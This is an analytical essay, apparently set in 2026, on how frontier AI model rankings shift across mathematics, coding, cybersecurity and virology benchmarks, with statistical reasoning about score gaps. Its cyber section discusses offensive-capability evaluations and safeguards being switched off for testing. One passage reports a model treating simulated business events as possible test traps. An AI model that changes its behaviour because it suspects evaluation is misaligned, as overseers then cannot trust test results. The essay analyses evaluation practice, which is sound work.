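At the end of 2025 OpenAI was clearly ahead on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems then in the set, or 31%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. The gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.5 is too big to be chance. Part of it may come from comparing an expensive version of one model with the ordinary version of another, since the standard GPT-5.2 was much closer to Opus 4.5.

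By June, a month after Epoch AI described mathematics as Claude's weak side, a Claude model had taken the lead on the hardest mathematics test in common use. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on a second version of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI tested both models in its own harness at maximum reasoning effort.

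OpenAI regained the lead in September, claiming 98% on Tier 4 in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The software company Vellum reproduces the more precise figures from OpenAI's table: 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

The percentages match 40, 36 and 30 problems solved out of 41, so Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 was four problems. If Fable 5.1 also missed the one problem that Astra missed, the two models differed on four problems and Astra solved all four. Two equally good models would produce that result in Astra's favour one time in 16. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, they differed on six problems and Astra solved five. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to Astra about one time in nine. Astra was probably better, but this test alone doesn't prove it.

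The top scores on Tier 4 are also close to the maximum. With a slope of 0.2, the difference between solving 39 and 40 of the 41 problems corresponds to 3.6 ECI points, which is larger than most of the disputed gaps between leading models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI paid for some of FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's scores. This arrangement can't have given OpenAI much of an advantage in June, when Fable 5 came out ahead.

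A newer test avoids both problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled by August 2026, so no model could have been trained on the answers. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

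A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, disproving one in 15 hours for $218 and proving the other in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 resolved none.

A score of two to none is weak evidence for a ranking, but Epoch AI also ran extra attempts with Astra, which it leaves out of the official score because the budgets and set-up varied. Counting the first run, Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its two successes weren't luck. Fable 5.1's two failures may have been bad luck, since even with a 50% chance of solving each problem, it would fail both a quarter of the time. Six more attempts at each would cost at most $3,600 and would largely settle whether luck explains the failures.

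Astra solved three more problems at least once in the extra attempts. Epoch AI gave no other model the same chance, so these solutions aren't evidence about Astra's lead over Claude. All of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

This test also probably measures more than mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof in ordinary mathematical language took 18 pages. The later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result missing from Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

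This makes Claude's zero more interesting, because the task is a long programming project as well as a piece of mathematics. The harness gives the model a command line and persistent memory, and lets it delegate work to subagents. If Claude's strength in long software tasks carried over, it should have helped here. By November, at least, Claude could manage very large formalisation projects. According to thezvi, Anthropic says that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That presumably cost far more than $300, and the mathematics was already known.

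New results on the Erdős problems will be harder to interpret. People had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI (2026). None of the models it had tested by then had training data recent enough to include a solution, but later models will, so testers will have to compare them on the problems that remain unsolved. Lower prices will also make results harder to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for their September predecessors, so the same $300 buys 25% more tokens.

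### Coding and long tasks

The coding half of the contrast is less solid. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, December 2025) collected the developers' own figures for SWE-bench Verified: 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test has 500 software bugs, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 was about four or five bugs. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the two models were statistically level on this test.

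Here is how GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 compare on software tests:

| Software test | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-ECI | 167 | 164 |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| WebDev Arena | 1762 | 1797 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 65.5% |

Claude leads only in the first row. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the Coding Agent Index itself, with each model in its own developer's coding tool. Journal du Net reports the Terminal-Bench and WebDev Arena scores. In Terminal-Bench the model completes tasks through a computer's command line, and in WebDev Arena people compare websites built by different models. The FrontierSWE figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which covers Anthropic's November launch.

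The 2.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench is too small to mean much. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 56% on the same test, so Astra's score varies between testers by nearly as much as its lead. The nine-point gap on FrontierSWE is harder to dismiss, particularly because it favours OpenAI in results published with an Anthropic launch.

It is unclear whether Astra and Fable 5.1 really rank in opposite orders in mathematics and software engineering. Astra's lead in mathematics is probably real, but Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering depends on which benchmarks we count. Epoch AI's index is limited to the software benchmarks in its general pool, and a different selection gives a tie or an Astra lead.

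Astra had also caught up in operating a computer, one of the skills behind Burnham's "Claudiness" component. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, Astra scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%.

Anthropic's later models did take a lead on agentic coding benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 8.5 points above Astra, and that Fable 5.2 scored 67.6%. The best OpenAI score on the public leaderboard that thezvi cites was 58.2%, for GPT-6.1 Sol. On FrontierSWE, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, ahead of Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. But these comparisons are between new Claude models and an older OpenAI model.

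The gap nearly closed when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On FrontierCode, which tests changes to existing code, Fable 5.2 scored 45.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 44.2%, according to Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*. Fable cost $44.70 per task and Astra $5.97. Seven Astra attempts cost less than one Fable attempt, so a user who can check the results and keep the best one would probably do better with Astra, despite its lower score.

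Even Claude models don't rank consistently against each other in coding. On ProgramBench, Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, and Fable 5.2, the newest and most capable overall, scored 85.6%.

Models can rank differently again on long tasks outside software, and being able to write software for days doesn't guarantee success at them. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 did poorly on its Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a business for a simulated year. The model paid 40% more for its stock, struggled with memory and took few financial risks, partly because it treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as possible traps set to test it.

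METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks, is the most direct measure of ability on long tasks. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that the horizon doubled with every five ECI points. If that relationship still held, Astra's two-point general lead over Fable 5.1 in September would imply a horizon about 1.3 times as long as Fable's. But Fable's three-point lead on the software index would, at the same rate, imply a horizon 1.5 times as long as Astra's. The two indices imply opposite orders, so neither can replace METR's own measurement.

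### When one model leads everywhere

Sometimes one model leads in every domain tested. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis published six new indices, covering finance, law, healthcare, strategy and operations, engineering, and economics, adding to its indices for coding and agentic work. Claude Fable 5 came first in all eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second in six, and GPT-5.5 in the other two. Fable 5 also led all three main leaderboards on Arena, where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

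A clean sweep of all eight domains would be surprising if the winner's general lead were small. Under the previous section's assumption of independent domain deviations with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model with a one-point general lead over a rival would beat it in every domain only 1.5% of the time. The figure rises to 36% with a five-point lead and 93% with a ten-point lead. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point (162.5 to 161.7) in Epoch AI's list of record holders, but Artificial Analysis tested the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was probably further behind.

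The more likely explanation is that the eight indices measure overlapping skills. Most professional work involves reading documents, following a long brief and producing a file, whether the subject is law or finance. A model that is good at these tasks will score higher on several indices. None of the eight tested hard mathematics, virology or breaking into networks, so the sweep is weak evidence that Fable 5 would have led in those areas too.

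It also didn't last. The results came out the day before OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6, and by September Astra had tied with a newer Claude on the Coding Agent Index. Below first place, the order of GPT-5.5, two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 already varied a lot by domain in July.

Changing the tests in an index can remove a model's overall lead. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* follows Artificial Analysis's general index through three versions over about a week in September. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second. The models themselves had not changed by the third version, but they tied at 53 after the index added Terminal-Bench and a test of workflow automation.

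### One ability, or many that developers pay for

If one company's models are better at software and another's at mathematics, the difference should be mostly noise in the "deep" world Burnham describes in his essay for Epoch AI. In his "contingent" world, it reflects what each developer invested in.

AI systems have developed both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word in ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

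To tell the two worlds apart, Burnham suggests finding an unusual task that is absent from the training data and checking whether models' scores on it follow their general capability, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Researchers also tend to notice benchmarks that top models fail, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

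Developers spend heavily on specialised training environments, such as simulations of a particular industry's work. This spending is stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile, because developers would have little reason to pay for each industry separately if one general ability covered them all. It isn't conclusive, though, since training on those environments might also improve performance on unrelated tasks.

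Claude's rise in mathematics looks like the result of deliberate work. With a slope of 0.2, going from Opus 4.5's 10% on Tier 4 to Fable 5's 88% would take 21 ECI points. That would put Opus 4.5 at about 141, well below OpenAI's much older o3, which isn't credible. Claude's mathematics therefore seems to have improved faster than its general capability. The calculation is weakened by the fact that Fable 5 was tested on a revised version of Tier 4, and the real slope may be steeper than 0.2.

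Robotics fits the deep world better. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.2 64.9%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's robot skills extend to tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. Fable 5.2's general ECI was about nine points higher than Fable 5.1's, so a slope of 0.17, which is ordinary for a benchmark, would account for the whole jump. The two September models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were close in general capability and also scored about the same. This is roughly the pattern Burnham's test looks for. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and nobody outside the company can check what it trained the model on.

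General ability probably explains most of the difference in performance between models, with targeted training deciding the order of those that are otherwise close.

### Rankings after equal training

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the effect of targeted training directly. A model whose developer trained it on many similar questions will beat an equally able model that has never seen the format. So before each test, they gave every model the same fine-tuning, or further training, on examples from that benchmark. They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

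After fine-tuning, the rankings agreed much more closely across all the benchmarks, and a single dimension explained almost all the variation in scores. This suggests that much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings comes from differences in how well models have been prepared for each test, and that models otherwise differ mainly in one general ability to learn what a task requires.

The reversals still matter. A company that wants a coding assistant needs the model that codes best now, and it is buying the preparation that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for along with the model. The current ranking also matters for someone who misuses a model as released. But someone who can fine-tune a model before using it should care more about how models rank after equal training, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. For such models, a low score in a dangerous domain may mean only that the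 developer never trained for it.

The experiment used downloadable models and conventional benchmarks, so its result may not hold for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks that take days. Outsiders can't retrain those models freely, and examples of multi-day projects are much more expensive to produce than exam questions. The models' developers could run the experiment, but until one does, we can't say whether Claude and GPT would still rank differently in coding and mathematics with the same preparation.

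## Cyber tests: the leader depends on the task

A model may be good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working attacks, or good at both but unable to sustain a long operation. Cyber benchmarks test these skills in different proportions, so two accurate rankings of "cyber capability" can disagree.

### Four kinds of task

| Task | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
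| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated challenge | A small, self-contained system with a known weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag" |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network of many machines | Reaching a target many steps away |
| Vulnerability discovery | Real software | A genuine flaw that nobody had reported |
| Exploit development | A description of a known flaw | A working attack that uses it |

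AISI sorts its isolated challenges into four levels. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest as suitable for someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest for someone with at least ten years in the field.

The categories overlap. To solve an isolated challenge, a model usually has to find a weakness and then exploit it. But there is always a weakness to find, and false alarms don't lower the model's score because only a correct flag earns points. Someone searching real software doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to check every alarm. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, blurred this distinction by treating AISI's results on challenges and ranges as a measure of finding vulnerabilities.

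### GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

AISI's margins were ±8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and ±8.7 for Mythos Preview. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 11.8 points if these margins are standard errors, or about 6 if they are 95% intervals. Either way, the 2.8-point gap is less than half a standard error, so it provides almost no evidence about which model is better.

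The test also appears to be small. AISI gave each model five attempts at each challenge, and the four percentages match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, which would mean there were 21 expert challenges and GPT-5.5 led by three successful attempts. AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than that lead. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put it at 73%, which would have placed it above GPT-5.5.

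A better analysis would compare the models task by task, because both attempted the same challenges. A hard challenge lowers both scores, so it affects the gap between them much less. The standard error of 11.8 points is calculated as if the two scores came from unrelated sets of challenges. If the models' success rates on individual challenges had a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison would cut the standard error to 5.3 points.

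More attempts per challenge would also help. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a challenge, its score on that challenge has a standard error of 22 points after five attempts and 7 points after fifty. But if the 21 challenges happen to suit one model, AISI can correct for that only by adding more challenges. Even with pairing, it would take about 300 challenges to bring the standard error down to half of a 2.8-point gap, which probably isn't worth the effort for such a small difference.

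The first results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, were just as close. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and both averaged around 22 steps. This reversed the ranking from the expert challenges, where GPT-5.5 was ahead, but neither lead was meaningful.

Then AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and updated its results for both models:

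| Range | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial controls, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they can attack industrial equipment.

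A lead of six completions to three on The Last Ones could easily be chance. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). For Cooling Tower, p is 0.21.

The two ranges together give stronger evidence. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in nine of 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the models were equally good on each range, one would lead the other by six or more successes in total about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better at ranges, though the evidence falls short of the usual 5% standard.

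Settling this would be cheap. If the true success rates on The Last Ones are 60% and 30%, about 42 attempts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A run with AISI's full budget of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the 64 extra runs would cost about $5,400, though newer models may be more expensive.

Even if further runs confirmed the difference, it would not make this a resolved reversal, because the comparison has to use the same version of Mythos Preview on both tests. GPT-5.5's small lead on expert challenges was over the first checkpoint, and the convincing results on the ranges came from the newer one. Combining the best-known figure from each report would therefore mix results from two different checkpoints.

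AISI's longest challenges don't clearly rank one model above the other either. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI found that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so Mythos Preview's lead on these six depends on a single task and the token cap.

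### Models that keep up on challenges and fall behind on ranges

Downloadable models provide better evidence that challenges and ranges measure different things. On isolated challenges, GLM-5.2, from China, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels, but on the range The Last Ones it averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the challenges, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 probably also trails Opus 4.5 on the challenges, in which case V4-Pro ranks above Sonnet 4.5 on the challenges and below it on the range.

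AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the security knowledge for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a person working with the model could keep track of the plan, but a person with little security knowledge couldn't supply a missing technique.

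Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed it once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures exploit development using 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. A model earns partial credit as it gains more control over the target, and the final stage is being able to run any code on it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average of the leading American models as 76.2%.

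Kimi K3's 32% is all partial credit. It reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. For an attacker who needs to take over a machine, Kimi K3 is therefore much further behind the leaders than the scores suggest, and the eight-point difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 may not matter. But Kimi K3 did sometimes take over the whole network on the range, where it could chain together easier weaknesses.

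### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI combines many of these tests into a Cyber-ECI. For mathematics and software engineering, it selects the relevant benchmarks from its general index, but that index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general collection and estimates all the difficulties, slopes and capabilities again. The last step, refitting each model's capability to its cyber scores alone, is the same as for the other domains.

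A model's published general ECI and its Cyber-ECI come from different calculations, so a small gap between them may reflect the methods rather than any special hacking ability. Comparing two models' Cyber-ECIs is more reliable, since both come from the same calculation.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version with about fifteen benchmarks. It drew a straight line through the progress since early 2025 and estimated how far ahead of that line each new model was:

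| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3–13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1–5 |

Both models appeared in April 2026, so Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 by about four months of normal progress. Epoch AI calls it "much better" than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The two models' intervals overlap, but if their errors are independent and roughly normal, there is a 93% chance that Mythos Preview was really further ahead.

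Part of the earlier disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 arose because there were results from two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations on 7 April. Real results therefore supported both the claim that the models were equal and the claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead.

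The other cause was saturation, which means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the best models. Suppose two models are five ECI points apart and a test has a slope of 0.2. If the test is so easy that the models are 20 and 25 points above its difficulty, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. On a harder test, with a difficulty halfway between the two models, they score 38% and 62%. The ECI gap is the same, but on the easy test a few faulty questions could hide it.

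Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on two established tests, Cybench and CyberGym. The gap became visible on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitGym is particularly useful because it tests models on 898 software flaws, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the test's flaws allow an attacker to run code of their choice. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploits 292 of them has a raw score of 33% and an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment doesn't change the order of models on ExploitGym, but it can change how much a lead on the test counts in the index. Epoch AI found that any cap of 50% or more gave similar results.

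The new tests soon began to saturate too. In September OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39% when the test used recent flaws instead of historical ones, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*. Astra may have seen discussions of the older flaws during training, and the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. A model with a perfect score on the original could lose its lead on the newer version, so the two versions need separate rankings.

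Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a wider move from staged challenges to more realistic operations. This is a sensible response to saturation, but it changes what the tests measure. A model can fall in the ranking because the new tests depend more on planning, even if it is still as good at the individual techniques.

The Cyber-ECI mainly measures exploit development. Only one benchmark in the June version, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, deals specifically with defence. Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. Several benchmarks, including a set of challenges and 15 simulated networks, are OpenAI's own, and their results come from its reports on its models. They help compare GPT models with each other but add little to a comparison with Claude.

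### Finding flaws

Evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker because, as of June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI instead looked at what happened after companies began using Mythos Preview to check their own software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the rise as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. That seems right, but the rise doesn't show that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them than other models. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as they had in 2025, an older model with the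 same success rate per dollar would have produced the same increase.

None of the companies' own accounts compares several models on the same code with the same budget either. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud division did say that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models.

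The curl project's experience comes closer. Curl is a widely used tool for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly searched it before Mythos Preview did. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools had already found practically everything Mythos Preview could find in curl. Another possible explanation is that curl had so few flaws left after years of checking that even a far better tool would have found almost nothing. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and the earlier tools a copy of the code from before any of them had searched it, then count how many of the flaws confirmed since then each tool finds.

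The security startup AISLE offers another reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. It claims that some small downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE's claim would be stronger evidence if the small models also raised few false alarms on code without flaws.

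Mythos Preview's clearest advantage may have been how few false alarms it raised. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, remarked on this, and so did curl's maintainers, despite the four in their own case. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week. It would confirm one flaw a week using a model with one real report in 20, and four using a model with one in five, even if both models would find the same flaws with unlimited checking.

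Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation helps with discovering flaws, because a working attack shows that a flaw is real. Better exploit development can therefore make a model more useful for discovery without making it better at spotting flaws. How much this helps depends on the user, but it benefits both small teams of defenders with little time and attackers, who need a working attack anyway.

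### The order in late 2026

The best evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular is a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so it was an outside tester but not an entirely independent one. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real products | 15% | 38% |
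| CyScenarioBench: long operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol on 34, a difference of more than five standard errors. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol missed, including one in a widely used database system. Because both models attempted the same challenges, these results are much better evidence of progress in finding flaws than the rise in reported flaws during Project Glasswing.

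Astra's lead over Sol ranged from 32 points on long operations to one point on evasion (avoiding detection). Another model slightly better than Sol at evasion could beat Astra there while losing by a wide margin on every other task. If defenders are watching the network, an attack's success may depend on evasion, and Astra would then be a smaller advance over Sol than its other scores suggest.

Irregular's difficulty labels didn't reliably predict the models' success rates. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The order of two models with similar totals could therefore depend on how many challenges of each type Irregular included.

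CyScenarioBench also allows a comparison between developers. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores reported by different companies were comparable:

| Model | Developer | CyScenarioBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
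| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |

Epoch AI got that confirmation in June, before Astra's release, so the comparison with Astra assumes that the test hasn't changed since. With only ten scenarios, the 22-point difference between Astra and Mythos 5 has a standard error of about 22 points in the worst case, where each model either always or never solves a given scenario, before accounting for both models facing the same scenarios. Scores for each scenario would show whether Astra was better throughout or mainly on two or three of them. Astra was probably better at long operations, but the two-point difference between Mythos Preview and Sol is too small to rank them.

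GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra tie for first on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Since both models have reached the maximum, success rates on this range can no longer rank them.

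The models still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On the same budget, someone could run the newer model about two and a half times as often. Speed could matter even more in a real attack, because defenders would have a day less to notice the intruder.

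A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect at the start. Sol presumably had the same advantage, so the mistake probably doesn't explain why it failed and the Astra models succeeded. But it does make their success less impressive, since they skipped part of the intended attack. The network also had no security staff responding to alarms, so Zero Energy is a weak test of evasion, the one skill on which Irregular found almost no progress.

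AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models. Irregular's report compares Astra only with Sol. We therefore can't use either report to rank Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4.

A smaller test of web security has a wider range of developers and a very different ranking. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gave models 100 private websites and web services to attack without seeing the source code. These were some of the results on 25 November:

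| Model | Developer | Solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 22 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 21 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12 |

The top three are indistinguishable, and their order depends on the counting rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 on the first attempt, the most of any model. The ten-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol is about 1.9 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence if both models had put equal effort into every task.

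A low score for Sol on BB Arena could reflect OpenAI's safeguards as much as Sol's skill at attacking websites. BB Arena records refusals, and a model that refuses to attack a website can't solve the task. When AISI and its American counterpart compared closed American models with Kimi K3, they switched off the closed models' safeguards, and the best of those models were far ahead. Running Sol again on the same 100 tasks with its safeguards off would show how much they affect its score.

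## Virology and biology tests: changing leaders and refused questions

Refusals complicate rankings even more in biology than in cyber. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, has a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but beat almost every other model on the few it answered. It could rank near the top or at the very bottom, depending on how the tester counts refusals.

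### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The best-known biology test in this area is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as a failed experiment, and 221 of them include an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed over 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

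Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, although they answered questions chosen to match their specialities. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%.

The correct answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how often someone reaches the same conclusion as they did. An expert average of 22.1% therefore doesn't mean that virologists get four in five decisions wrong at work. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. It also found a few cases where the models consistently disagreed with the answer key, which may be wrong in those cases.

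VCT leaves out the most hazardous material and covers methods that researchers use every day for good purposes, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger. The test is still more useful for ranking models than most alternatives, because they already have near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

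### Who has led on VCT

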